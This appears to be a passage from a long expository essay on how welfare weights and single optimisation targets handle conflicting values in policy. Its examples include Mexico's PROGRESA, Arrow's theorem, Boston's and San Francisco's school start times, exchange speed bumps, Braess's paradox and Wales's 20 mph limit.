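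Only people in the training data have to bid. For a common class of simple models, Sadi and colleagues prove that expected total payments stay below a fixed limit however many people take part. In tests on American census data, at most 20 people paid. When Sadi and colleagues linked the simulated values to people's working hours, training on those values raised total welfare by up to 5 per cent. The tests involved no real bidders, so they do not show what people would bid.

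Even honest bids depend on ability to pay, as the villagers' offers for home-care visits did. If a correct diagnosis is worth 1 per cent of income to each of two patients, one with an income of £100,000 would bid £1,000 and one with an income of £10,000 would bid £100. The system would then give an error about the richer patient ten times as much weight.

Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that some people may lack the money to bid their true values, and mention subsidies and non-monetary payments. A subsidy that covered every charge would remove the reason to bid honestly. The developer could instead multiply each bid by a factor that falls with income, much as British officials weight costs and benefits. Bidders would still have reason to be honest as long as they could not influence their own factor. But someone would have to choose how quickly the factor falls, which means setting a welfare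 weight that cannot be derived from the bids.

### Weights implied by Mexico's cash transfers

Governments have made allocation decisions for decades without stating weights. In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022) show how to infer weights consistent with such decisions. They studied PROGRESA, a programme that Mexico began in 1997. It paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20, if they met conditions such as regular school attendance and visits to a doctor. Within poor communities, a poverty score determined which households had priority.

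Björkegren and colleagues first estimated how much each kind of household gained from PROGRESA in consumption, children's health and school attendance. The government had introduced the programme in 320 randomly chosen villages in 1998 and in another 186 from 2000, so the researchers could compare similar households with and without it. They did this with a causal forest, a machine-learning technique. Consumption rose more in indigenous households than in others.

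They then compared these gains with the official ranking. Their model assumes that the ranking follows

weight × (gain in consumption + value of other gains + a constant) + error

where the constant stands for any value in paying a household regardless of the measured effects. A computer searches for the weights that make the actual ranking most likely. To see the logic, leave out everything except consumption. If the programme is worth 300 pesos to one household and 200 to another, and officials rank them level, the second household's weight must be one and a half times the first's.

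Indigenous households ranked 47 per cent higher than otherwise similar households, but they gained so much more from the programme that the ranking was consistent with giving their welfare a weight 11.7 per cent lower. The reported error suggests the weight was between about 4 and 19 per cent lower. With equal weights, their priority would have been about four times that of similar households instead of about one and a half times.

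The result could have arisen even if officials cared no less about indigenous people, because the poverty score estimated how poor a household was, not how much it would gain from the money. Any government that puts the poorest first will seem to give a low weight to a group that gains much more from the money than equally poor households do. The method also assumes that policymakers place no value on outcomes missing from the model.

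Another estimate shows that reading the weights as intentions can be misleading. The central estimate for health implies that the ranking counted preventing a day of sickness in a young child as a loss equal to 8 per cent of a day's consumption. It is hard to believe that any official wanted children to be ill, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

Even if the weights were precise and matched what officials intended, they would describe only what officials valued, not what officials ought to have valued. Kasy suggests reading such weights as a measure of social power, because they show whose interests the people in charge represent. If a government used them as the target for its next programme, that programme would reflect the same distribution of power.

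Weights inferred from past policy are more useful for an audit. Officials who learn of the lower weight on indigenous households can change the score, or explain why poverty should take priority over expected gains. Björkegren and colleagues also calculated that equal weights would have raised average consumption by about 2 per cent, but young children would have been ill on about 3 per cent more days, and poorer and larger households would have had less priority.

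They also compared the implied weights with the views of 315 Mexican residents surveyed in 2021. The residents' answers implied a weight about 6 per cent lower on indigenous households than on others, though the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from equal treatment. This broad agreement with the policy does not justify it either, because a majority can undervalue a minority in a survey as well as in an election.

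In 2003 the government expanded the programme and used a new score that gave older and smaller households more priority. The implied weight on indigenous households rose to roughly the same level as everyone else's, and most of the extra weight on poorer households disappeared.

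## Whether a single score can settle conflicts of value

A government that has chosen its welfare weights can score each policy and pick the one with the highest score. This assumes that the judgements behind the scores can be combined into one ranking. But several theorems show that plausible requirements for such a ranking contradict one another, and some philosophers argue that certain options cannot be ranked.

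### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three councillors must decide how to spend the grant, and have added a third option, extra home visits, to the bus and the day centre.

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | Bus | Day centre | Visits |
| Baker | Day centre | Visits | Bus |
| Clark | Visits | Bus | Day centre |

Two of the three prefer the bus to the day centre, two prefer the day centre to the visits, and two prefer the visits to the bus. No set of scores can match these majority preferences, because the first two require the bus to score higher than the visits, and the third requires the opposite.

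In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules run into trouble too. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group, with ties allowed but no circles, and set four conditions:

1. The rule produces a ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it higher.
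3. The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
4. No single person's preferences always decide the result.

No rule meets all four. Majority voting fails the first, as the councillors' circle shows, and a points system fails the third. If an option gets two points for each first place and one for each second, all three options tie on three points. If Clark then moves the bus above the visits, the bus has four points and the day centre still has three. The bus is now ahead of the day centre, although nobody has changed their mind about those two.

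The theorem rules out a formula that derives a society's goal from people's rankings alone, whatever those rankings are. Majority voting still works for some questions. If councillors are choosing how much to spend, and each prefers amounts closer to their own ideal, their votes will not produce a cycle in which each amount loses to another.

A target can also use more information than Arrow allowed. The rankings show that Ahmed prefers the bus, but not how much he would gain from it. If the council measures each resident's gain on a common scale, it can add up the gains and rank the options by their totals, which cannot form a circle. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds if the council knows how strongly each person feels but cannot compare one person's feelings with another's. Avoiding the result this way therefore requires comparisons between people, and those depend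 on welfare weights.

Comparing welfare does not resolve Sen's conflict between liberty and the Pareto test, which the example of Prude and Lewd illustrated. Sen's condition of minimal liberty requires that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of outcomes. In the example, each man's right settles one comparison and the Pareto test settles a third. The three comparisons form a circle, so a designer who wants a score for each outcome must override either one man's right or a preference that both men share. Robert Nozick suggested leaving rights out of the ranking. Rights would first remove some options, and a society could then rank the rest.

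### Populations of different sizes

Comparing welfare is also not enough when a policy affects who will exist. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, draws on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One of them can be illustrated with a population of 1,000 people whose welfare is 100, on a scale where 100 is excellent and a life at 3 or below is barely worth living.

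| Change | Condition that applies |
|---|---|
| Raise the 1,000 people to 101 and add a million people at 1 | Adding lives worth living while everyone else gains does not make things worse |
| Put everyone at 2 | If the worse-off group is large enough, equality slightly above its level is at least as good |
| Raise everyone to 3 | Making everyone in an equal population better off is an improvement |
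| Go back to 1,000 people at 100 | Some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living |

If a million is large enough for the second condition, no step makes things worse and one makes them better. But the last step returns to the starting point, so the first population would have to be better than itself. Any score must therefore break at least one condition. Total welfare breaks the last condition, because the large population at 3 has a total of about 3 million, compared with 100,000 for the small one. Average welfare breaks the first condition, because the average falls from 100 to about 1.

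Eckersley argues that, without political agreement on which condition to give up, it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a system that makes high-stakes decisions. Learning the target from people's judgements would not avoid the problem, because the judgements themselves rank outcomes in a circle.

Eckersley proposes leaving some comparisons open instead. At least two of the four comparisons must be open, because any three would settle the fourth. A system could also assign probabilities to different rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the conditions' probabilities of being broken add up to at least 100 per cent, and at least one of them must be 25 per cent or more.

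These theorems matter for decisions about fertility treatment or the distant future, but not for a choice among 150 applicants who already exist. Eckersley conjectures that similar results hold for conflicts between freedom, knowledge and other goods. The theorems also do not show that every score is wrong. Some philosophers accept that a vast population of barely worthwhile lives could be best, and they can consistently use total welfare as their score. A system that leaves comparisons undecided still has to act, and Eckersley concedes that doing nothing, asking a supervisor and choosing at random are all imperfect.

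### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some choices are hard even when the facts are clear. Suppose a council can pay for either a night nurse for people dying at home or a youth club. The councillors know what each would achieve, and judge neither to be better. If the two were equal, any small improvement to the club, such as opening for an extra hour a week, would make it the better option. But the councillors still judge neither to be better after such an improvement, so the two were not equal. Chang calls such options "on a par", while others call them incomparable or incommensurable.

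Scores cannot represent the judgement that neither the nurse nor the club is better, and that the improved club is still no better than the nurse. Suppose the nurse has score N, the club C and the improved club C⁺, where C⁺ is greater than C. If N equals C, then C⁺ is greater than N, so the improved club should rank above the nurse. If N and C differ, either the nurse or the original club should rank above the other.

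In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025) argues that systems designed as optimisers cannot recognise hard choices. A self-driving car, for example, picks its path using a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress and other aims. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the result is a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear which risks.

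Some systems avoid weights by listing the Pareto set, which contains every option that cannot be improved on one objective without a loss on another. The set doesn't show which choices are hard either. If the objectives are preventing falls and planting flowers, it may include both a project that prevents a hundred falls and one that plants a single flower bed, even though the choice between them is easy.

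Some philosophers think that when a choice between two options is hard, one is better or they are equal, and we just cannot tell which. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) also defends the view that any two options can be ranked. Suppose two sisters could each become a doctor or a musician, and neither life is better. Under the first plan, a coin toss decides which sister becomes the doctor and which the musician. Under the second, a coin toss decides whether both become doctors or both become musicians, and each also gets £500. The second plan seems better for both sisters because it gives each the same chance of each life, plus the money. But if the lives are incomparable, two slightly richer doctors are not better off overall than a doctor and a musician, and neither are two slightly richer musicians. The second plan would then be better even though none of its possible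 results is better than any possible result of the first.

A defender of hard choices can accept that strange conclusion. Even if a complete ranking exists, we can't tell from the argument where the nurse and the club stand in it. A council with a single target would still choose one, and the extra hour at the club might decide which. This does no harm in a minor choice, because either option is reasonable. But when much is at stake, officials may mistake an arbitrary result for a discovery about which project matters more.

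### A value as a constraint or as an objective

Designers can write some values as constraints instead of putting them all into the score, but a constrained value may then be met only to the required minimum. Suppose a council has £100,000 for buses and wants to carry as many passengers as possible. Each £1,000 carries 500 passengers in the town or 100 in the villages. If the council requires at least £20,000 for the villages, the best solution spends exactly £20,000 there. It would do the same if each £1,000 carried 499 passengers in the villages, even though moving another £1,000 there would mean carrying only one fewer passenger overall. Laufer and colleagues describe the same pattern in housing, where a developer who must include some rent-stabilised flats builds the minimum number and maximises profit on the rest.

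Suppose the council drops the minimum and counts each village passenger as w passengers. All the money goes to the town if w is below 5 and to the villages if it is above 5. The split would be less extreme if each extra bus on a route attracted fewer passengers than the last, but any village service could still disappear if the town routes carried enough passengers per pound. A constraint prevents this, because the villages keep their £20,000 however many passengers the town could gain.

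Constraints therefore suit rights and basic protections, and objectives suit goods of which more is always better. Laufer and colleagues give an example of each being used where the other would fit better. A city may hire private bus companies that maximise profit, and make access for poor districts a condition of the contract. Those districts may get far less service than they would from a public agency that maximised access within its budget. Safety is the opposite case, since a car maker that maximised it would build a car that never moved. A council can combine the two methods by guaranteeing a minimum level of service and giving extra weight to service above it, but it then has to choose both the minimum and the weight.

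### Boston's school start times

In 2017 Boston's public schools used optimisation first for their bus routes and then for their start times. The two are linked because one bus can serve up to three schools in a morning if the schools start at different times. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) designed the methods at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and describe them in *From School Buses to Start Times*. The new routes took 50 buses off the road and saved about $5 million a year without changing the average ride length.

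Start times raised more conflicts. Teenagers' body clocks make early starts bad for their sleep and health, but 74 per cent of Boston's high-school students started before 8 a.m. After consulting the public, the district settled on four aims: later starts for high schools, earlier finishes for elementary schools, priority for schools with many special-education pupils, and transport savings that could be spent in classrooms. It also wanted to share the benefits fairly. The target was a weighted average of the district's objectives, and the team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs between them.

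The proposed schedule did much better on these aims. Only 6 per cent of high-school students would start before 8 a.m., and the share of elementary pupils who finished after 4 p.m. would fall from 33 to 15 per cent. Bertsimas and colleagues estimated that the schedule would make up to $18 million available for classrooms. According to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), about 54 per cent of students in each major racial and ethnic group would start between 8 and 9 a.m. Under the old schedule, that was the most common slot only for white students.

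Boston's computer-generated school schedule would have changed the start time at 84 per cent of schools. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that one school in the Dorchester district would open at 7.15 instead of 8.30, and some elementary schools would move from 9.30 to 7.15. Parents faced new childcare bills, and some would have to manage three different bus schedules. More than 8,000 people signed a petition. About two weeks after publishing the times, the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew them because they had caused more disruption to families "than we intended", according to a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*.

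The four aims did not include keeping changes small, so the failure came partly from an incomplete target. Designers can add that aim. *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem* (2018) describes another district that wanted start times to move as little as possible and the changes to be spread evenly. Even then, someone in Boston would have had to decide how much disruption was worth accepting for healthier teenagers. The Regulatory Review notes that a more stable schedule in Boston would also have been less equal.

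It is hard to tell whose values the withdrawal served. Ito writes in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that he co-signed an article critical of the plan, then changed his mind after meeting its designers. They showed him a photograph in which nearly all the protesters were white, although white families made up only about 15 per cent of the school population. He came to think that people who understood the aims would have judged the new schedule better on the whole. But the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil-rights group, also opposed the plan because poorer families had less flexibility to adjust, so the protest was not merely a defence of privilege.

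The consultation had included 17 public meetings and reached about 10,000 people. It established broad aims but did not show how the new times would affect each family. Rehak argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025) that people must agree politically on a target before a system can optimise it. Boston's officials believed they had that agreement, but many parents discovered what they would not give up only when they saw a schedule. Agreement on general aims was therefore not enough.

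### San Francisco's second attempt

Two of Boston's designers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, later worked with Zhen Lian on start times for San Francisco's 133 public schools. They simplified the estimate of bus costs so that a computer could produce a schedule in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue teaches, reports that they narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand good ones. Officials could then add requirements by ticking boxes in an online spreadsheet and see the best schedules that met them. The aim was a "good enough" schedule rather than the highest score on a fixed target.

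Officials settled on new times in April 2021, and schools adopted them that autumn. The change saved nearly $5.5 million a year and aligned the finishing times of many nearby elementary schools so that teachers could train together. Accounts differ on how large a part families played. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, write that parents and head teachers used the tools to explore the trade-offs, whereas UVA Darden and the summary of the original study, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, mention only policymakers.

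The district surveyed families and staff in 2022, after the change, and UVA Darden reports that a majority of elementary-school parents and staff approved. However, Georgia Tech's *Surprise?*, a student project, found that families' satisfaction averaged only 3.26 on a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is very satisfied. The average was 2.98 among African American families and 2.90 among Native American families.

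The interactive tools may have helped, but the circumstances differed too. A California law required later starts by 2022, so officials could not keep the old times as Boston did. The pandemic had also kept pupils at home, so families had to form new routines anyway when schools reopened. Comparing only two cities is not enough to separate these causes.

Drossman and colleagues tested whether repeated exchanges help on a simplified version of the problem, with ten schools and three possible start times. One language model ran the optimisation while others played parents, head teachers and officials, each with a hidden formula for scoring schedules. In nearly 3,500 conversations, the models found the schedule with the highest hidden score 65 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent after a single exchange. So even someone with a complete set of priorities may fail to convey them in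 a single exchange. But each simulated person had a formula from the start, so the test cannot show whether real parents have one or form their priorities as they see the options.

### Rewriting moral views as rankings

Some philosophers reply that a score can represent almost any moral view. Suppose someone believes that it is wrong to break a promise, even to prevent two other people from breaking theirs. Her rule can be expressed as maximising a score, even though following it leaves more promises broken overall. She can rank every outcome in which she breaks a promise below every outcome in which only other people do, so that choosing the highest-ranked outcome gives the same answer as her rule. Philosophers such as James Dreier and Douglas Portmore call this "consequentialising" a moral view.

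The method has limits as a way to build public targets. Each person's ranking puts their own promises first, so two people with the same moral view need different rankings. A council could adopt a ranking for its own conduct that puts outcomes where it breaks its promises last, but that would not be a ranking of what is best for everyone. The method also cannot produce scores if the underlying judgements form a circle or leave options unranked. Finally, we need to know that an act is wrong before we can place it in the ranking. A designer could represent any view that sorts acts into permitted and forbidden by giving every permitted act a score of 1 and every forbidden act a score of 0, but the scores would not help anyone decide which group an act belongs in.

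### Returning several defensible options

A system could instead return several options and leave the choice to people. Wang proposes a set of targets whose weights differ slightly but are all reasonable. If the same option scores highest on every target, the system chooses it; otherwise, it flags a hard choice.

The council could apply this to its grant. Suppose the councillors give villagers a weight of 1 and think any weight from 1 to 3 is reasonable for tenants. With the welfare gains given earlier, the bus wins at the lowest weight and the day centre at the highest, so the system flags the choice. It would still flag the choice if the bus's benefit to each villager rose from 6 to 6.5 points, as the small-improvement test requires. Raising the benefit to 11 would make the bus better at every weight in the range.

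Wang also describes a larger example, in which researchers simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers in the United States. They removed any policy that did worse than another on every measure and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

A range of weights is easier to defend than a single weight, but someone still has to choose the range. If it is too narrow, the system will treat a contested choice as settled, and if it is too wide, the system will flag almost everything. Wang's proposal is also untested, and a car in traffic cannot stop to consult anyone. When there is time, people can sometimes resolve a hard choice by deliberating until they prefer one option. A system could do something similar only by changing its own objectives, and Wang is unsure whether designers should allow that.

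### The reasons behind a ranking

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that rankings record what people choose but not why. *The Specification Trap* makes a similar objection to relying on recorded judgements. A ranking cannot show, for instance, that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. When a society turns against slavery, a list of its preferences shows that they changed, but not the arguments that made the change an improvement.

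Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would represent values along with the reasons for them and the connections between them. Such a model should separate lasting values from addictions and passing fashions, represent goods that people share, and apply values to new situations. For example, an assistant might work out that a user who asks about health wants energy and joy rather than the longest possible life. They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples.

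Recording people's reasons in more detail could have helped in Boston. A parent who objected to a 7.15 start because she had no childcare might have accepted it if the district had paid for a breakfast club, but the district could not have learned that from her preferred start time alone. Yet reasons can conflict as sharply as rankings. A teenager's need for sleep and a younger child's need for a parent at home are both good reasons, and describing them more fully does not determine which should take priority. Designers would also have to make normative judgements to distinguish lasting values from mere pressure or habit.

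A government making a single decision may need only a score that ranks the options correctly. If it reuses the score in new conditions, the reasons behind the ranking also matter. Suppose two members of a school board both prefer later high-school starts, one because teenagers need sleep and the other because poorer students currently have the earliest starts. If new research found that early starts did no harm to sleep, the first member might change her mind while the second did not. If the district had recorded only their rankings, the research would give it no reason to ask either of them again.

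## When delay and effort improve results: markets, roads and benefit claims

Some systems give better results when their designers deliberately add delay. Most of the targets described so far reward using less time, money and effort, so a system optimised for them will cut delay wherever it can.

### Desirable inefficiency

In *Desirable Inefficiency*, Ohm and Frankle describe computer systems that look wasteful for a simple task because they also solve a harder one. A machine can check whether the system has done the simple task, which they call the basic problem. Success at the harder task, the enhanced problem, depends on human judgement or values such as fairness and trust.

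A phone lock is an everyday example. The basic problem is to let in anyone who knows the passcode, and the enhanced problem is to keep thieves out without shutting out a forgetful owner. A four-digit code has 10,000 combinations, so a thief making ten guesses a second could try them all in about 17 minutes. If the phone makes the user wait a minute after every wrong guess, the same search takes about a week, while an owner who mistypes twice loses two minutes.

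Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed a similar defence against junk email in the early 1990s. The sender's computer would have to solve a small puzzle before each message. If a puzzle took one second, someone who sends 30 emails a day would hardly notice, but a spammer who sends 1,000 a minute would need 17 computers running constantly. Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton argued in 2004 that the scheme would fail, partly because spammers could hijack other people's computers to solve the puzzles. A delay like this works only if it falls on the people it is meant to stop.

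### A stock exchange with a speed bump

IEX, an American stock exchange, sends all orders through 38 miles of fibre-optic cable coiled in a box, which delays them by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). A blink takes about 400,000, according to CBS News' *"Flash Boys" get green light to launch stock exchange*. The law firm Katten notes that the delay also applies to messages leaving the exchange, such as trade confirmations.

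The delay is meant to limit a race between high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within microseconds. Suppose a pension fund wants more shares than any one exchange has for sale, so its broker splits the order among several. A fast trader who sees the first piece go through can reach the other exchanges before the remaining pieces, buy the shares there and sell them to the fund at a higher price. When the first piece goes through on IEX, the exchange delays news of it by 350 microseconds, and by then the remaining pieces have reached the other exchanges.

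IEX told its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that the delay also protects investors from trades at out-of-date prices. Suppose a share rises from $10.00 to $10.01 on another exchange while an investor's order on IEX still offers it at $10.00. The coil delays all traders equally, but IEX receives the new price without that delay, so it can update orders that follow the market before a fast trader can buy at the old price.

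Three rival exchange operators, Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and BATS, opposed IEX's application, Fortune (2016) reported. By Katten's count, approval took ten months, five amendments and nearly 450 comment letters. High-frequency traders argued that IEX was the unfair one because it denied them a return on the fast connections they had paid for. Ohm and Frankle accept that nothing in a market's technical rules makes these high-frequency trades unfair. Calling them unfair is a value judgement about what a market is for.

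Another worry was that a delayed price might no longer be available when an order arrived. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Beyond the Speed Bump* points out that any price from a distant exchange is slightly old, since light travels only 186 miles in a millisecond. The SEC's staff treated delays under a millisecond as too small to matter. This reasoning is a good answer for one exchange with one short delay, but the centre warned that 13 exchanges with different timings would interact in complex ways.

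### Trading in batches

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a more thorough remedy in 2015. Exchanges normally process orders one at a time as they arrive, so the fastest trader can take all of a profitable trade. Under the proposal, an exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then fill them together at a single price. If several traders noticed an out-of-date offer during the interval, they would have to outbid one another, and the seller would get the higher price.

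Suppose one firm is five microseconds faster than its rival. With continuous trading, it wins every race between them. With batches of 100,000 microseconds, its lead matters only when news arrives so close to the end of a batch that the faster firm's order gets in and the rival's doesn't, which happens about one time in 20,000. Firms would have little reason to spend money on such a lead. In 2010 a company opened a cable between Chicago and New Jersey that had cost about $300 million and cut the round trip by roughly three milliseconds.

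Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill later used messages sent to the London Stock Exchange to measure the races, including the failed attempts that ordinary trading data omit. Each share in the FTSE 100 index had about one race a minute. A typical race lasted five to ten microseconds, and races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. The researchers estimated that races cost investors about £5 on a trade of £100,000, and that the sums at stake in the world's share markets come to about $5 billion a year. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from nine weeks of trading on one exchange in 2015. An individual investor can easily overlook a loss of £5, which may help explain why demand for slower markets has been weak. Taiwan's stock exchange processed trades in batches every few seconds for years, but switched to continuous trading in 2020.

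### A new road that slows everyone down

In the trading race, each firm gains from being faster than the others, but all of them pay for the equipment. Drivers can harm one another in a similar way. In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make every driver's journey take longer.

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to the city each morning by one of two routes. They can cross a narrow bridge and then take a wide road, or take a different wide road and then cross a different narrow bridge. Each wide road takes 45 minutes whatever the traffic, and each bridge takes N/100 minutes, where N is the number of drivers who use it. The drivers divide equally between the two routes, so each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

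The city then builds a link from the end of the first bridge to the start of the second, so short that it takes no time. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a bridge takes only 40 minutes, compared with 45 for a wide road. Every driver therefore crosses both bridges, and the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching back alone, because either old route would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

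Adding a delay to the link can undo the damage, but only if it is long enough. Suppose drivers have to wait d minutes at the link and each bridge takes b minutes. An old route takes b + 45 minutes and the link route takes 2b + d. When drivers use both kinds of route, the times must be equal, so b = 45 − d and every journey takes 90 − d minutes.

| Wait at the link | Drivers who use it | Everyone's journey |
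|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 4,000 | 80 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 4,000 | 85 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 3,000 | 80 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 2,000 | 75 minutes |
| 25 minutes | 0 | 65 minutes |

A five-minute wait makes matters worse, because the drivers accept it and then sit in the same traffic. Waits of more than ten minutes help, and a 25-minute wait has the same effect as closing the link.

If the city could assign routes, it would do slightly better by letting 500 drivers use the link. They would take 45 minutes and the other 3,500 would take 67.5, for an average of 64.7. Navigation software that minimised total travel time would choose this plan, but software that gave each driver the quickest available route would bring back the 80-minute journey. The better plan requires 3,500 drivers to ignore a faster route they can see on the map.

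Real cases are hard to prove because cities usually change several things at once. When New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, traffic reportedly moved better than usual, but that was a Sunday.

### When slower parts make a faster whole

Braess's drivers lose time because of the road layout, but other systems break down because of haste. *When slower is faster* (Gershenson and Helbing, 2015) collects examples from crowds, traffic, factories and ecology. In simulations of people leaving a room, a crowd that pushes jams the exit and gets out later than a calm one. A study of aircraft evacuation found that pushing slows people down at narrow doors but speeds them up at wide ones.

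Gershenson and Helbing identify four necessary conditions for the effect:

1. The system has an instability.
2. Small disturbances grow, sometimes by setting off others.
3. The system then settles into a new state that is stable but inefficient.
4. In that state, the system is overloaded.

Motorways can meet all four. At 120 km/h, traffic flows freely up to about 15 vehicles per kilometre in each lane, compared with about 22 at 80 km/h, because slower cars need less space between them. Multiplying speed by density gives a maximum of about 1,800 vehicles an hour per lane at 120 km/h and 1,760 at 80 km/h, so a lower limit does not let more cars through in ideal conditions. But it makes cars travel at more similar speeds, so one driver's braking is less likely to grow into stop-and-go waves, which can cut a road's capacity by 30 per cent. When the road is nearly empty, no such waves form and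 the limit only makes journeys slower.

A chip factory made similar gains by leaving silicon wafers in their chemical baths slightly longer. This made it easier to coordinate the machine that moved them, and output rose by 30 per cent. Gershenson and Helbing speculate that very fast trading might also destabilise markets, but they do not test this.

### The 20 mph limit in Wales

In these examples, slowing parts of a system saves time overall, whereas a lower speed limit on residential streets usually lengthens drivers' journeys and reduces injuries. Its value therefore depends on how much weight the lost time is given against the injuries prevented. On 17 September 2023, Wales cut the default limit on restricted roads, mostly streets with lighting in built-up areas, from 30 to 20 mph. *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads* (Browning, 2026) reports that the length of road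 with a 20 mph limit rose from about 870 to 13,000 kilometres.

The Welsh Government's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Restricted Roads (20 mph Speed Limit) (Wales) Order* (2022) estimated the limit's effects over 30 years. It assumed that average speeds on the affected roads would fall from 22.2 to 19.5 mph. It priced the lost time using the UK's standard values, which draw on travellers' willingness to pay for quicker journeys.

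| Effect | Central estimate |
|---|---|
| Fewer deaths and injuries | +£1,391 million |
| More walking and cycling | +£505 million |
| Lower emissions | +£4.5 million |
| New signs and other direct costs | −£32.5 million |
| Longer journeys | −£6,351 million |
| **Total** | **−£4,483 million** |
| **Total without longer journeys** | **+£1,868 million** |

Even with the appraisal's highest estimate of the safety benefits, about £2.5 billion, the total would be more than £3 billion below zero. The appraisal also found that the total would improve to about −£2 billion if drivers slowed down by only half as much as expected, so the limit scores better on this measure when it reduces speeds less.

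The loss consists mainly of very small delays. The average trip would take less than a minute longer, and 74 per cent of the time cost comes from trips that would lengthen by less than two minutes. Leaving those trips out would turn the total into a gain of about £190 million. The appraisal cites studies which found that savings of less than five minutes have little or no value to travellers, but notes that official reviews considered this evidence too weak to justify changing the standard method. A good argument for that method is that small delays add up. Someone who loses a minute on each of two trips a day loses 12 hours a year, and if officials ignored every delay under two minutes, ten such policies could add a quarter of an hour to a journey at no recorded cost.

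The government published totals with and without journey times so that ministers could decide how much weight to give journey times, and the responsible minister declared that the benefits justified the costs. On the central estimates, the limit's benefits equal its costs when a lost minute is counted at about 29 per cent of its standard value. Ministers did not have to state such a figure. But a total that left out journey times would give no reason to stop at 20 mph, since a 10 mph limit would probably prevent more injuries.

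Casualties have fallen since the change. Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall* (October 2026) reports that, on 20 and 30 mph roads together, there were 37 per cent fewer collisions and 35 per cent fewer casualties in April to June 2026 than in the same months of 2023. Browning gives the fall in casualties as 584 people to 378. Drivers bear most of the delay, but they also benefit. About 400 fewer drivers and passengers were killed or injured on these roads in 2024–25 than in 2022–23, according to Nation.Cymru's *Biggest fall in road casualties among drivers and passengers* (2026).

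A comparison with the rest of Britain strengthens the case that the limit contributed. Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026) found that casualties on such roads fell by 23.8 per cent in Wales between mid-2023 and the end of 2024, compared with a 5.2 per cent fall in England and a 3.1 per cent rise in Scotland. On faster Welsh roads, casualties rose by 4.4 per cent, possibly because some drivers moved to those roads. If so, the figures for slower roads overstate the benefit. OSR, the UK's statistics regulator, points out a lack of official data on how much traffic uses roads with each limit. It recommends comparing three years of collisions before and after the change, and advises scepticism about confident claims of cause.

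Counts of serious injuries are harder to interpret. *Reform wants Wales's 20mph limit scrapped* (Peters, 2026) reports that the party Reform called for an end to the limit after 1,361 people were killed or seriously injured in 2025. Dyfed-Powys Police switched in 2023 to a recording system that classifies more injuries as serious, so the 2025 total is not directly comparable with totals from before the switch. Senedd Research found that deaths and serious injuries on 20 and 30 mph roads fell by 11 per cent by the end of 2024, or by 17.4 per cent after adjusting for differences in recording.

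Public support fell sharply. In a representative survey in 2020, 81 per cent of adults favoured a 20 mph limit. In the 2021 consultation, 53 per cent of about 6,000 respondents opposed it, though people with strong views are more likely to respond. After the change, nearly 470,000 people signed a petition to reverse it. In February 2026, after a public review, Skates (2026), then the Welsh transport secretary, proposed changes to some limits on trunk roads. In the column *20mph and all that*, Davies (2026), a Labour politician who defends the limit, concedes that it is still widely disliked and that commentators often list it among the reasons for Labour's defeat in May 2026.

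The independent evaluation may clarify how much of the fall is due to the limit. An initial report is due in 2026, an interim one in 2027 and a final one in 2029. In May 2026 the Welsh Government (2026) said that the evaluator would begin the second stage of the work in October and would then judge whether the available traffic data were good enough to use.

### Effort as a way to screen claimants

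Governments also delay people who claim benefits, through queues, interviews and long forms. Most of this delay is unplanned, but the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that a tiresome application can improve targeting. If an agency can't tell who is poor, it can make claiming take longer, and people who need the money least may decide that it isn't worth the trouble.

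Suppose a town has £60,000 to give to 1,000 people. Half of them earn £8 an hour and half earn £24, but officials don't know who earns which wage. Without a queue, everyone claims and gets £60. If the town instead offers £120 to anyone who queues for six hours, the queue costs a low earner £48 in lost wages and a high earner £144. Only the low earners queue, and each is left with £72 after lost wages.

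Exactly the right people have queued, but these low earners have spent £24,000 worth of time in line. Each low earner is £12 better off than with equal shares, and each high earner is £60 worse off. The queue therefore raises total welfare only if a pound counts at least five times as much for a low earner as for a high earner. If high earners make three times as much as low earners, the British government's exponent of 1.3 makes a pound count about 4.2 times as much for a low earner, so the queue would narrowly fail to raise total welfare.

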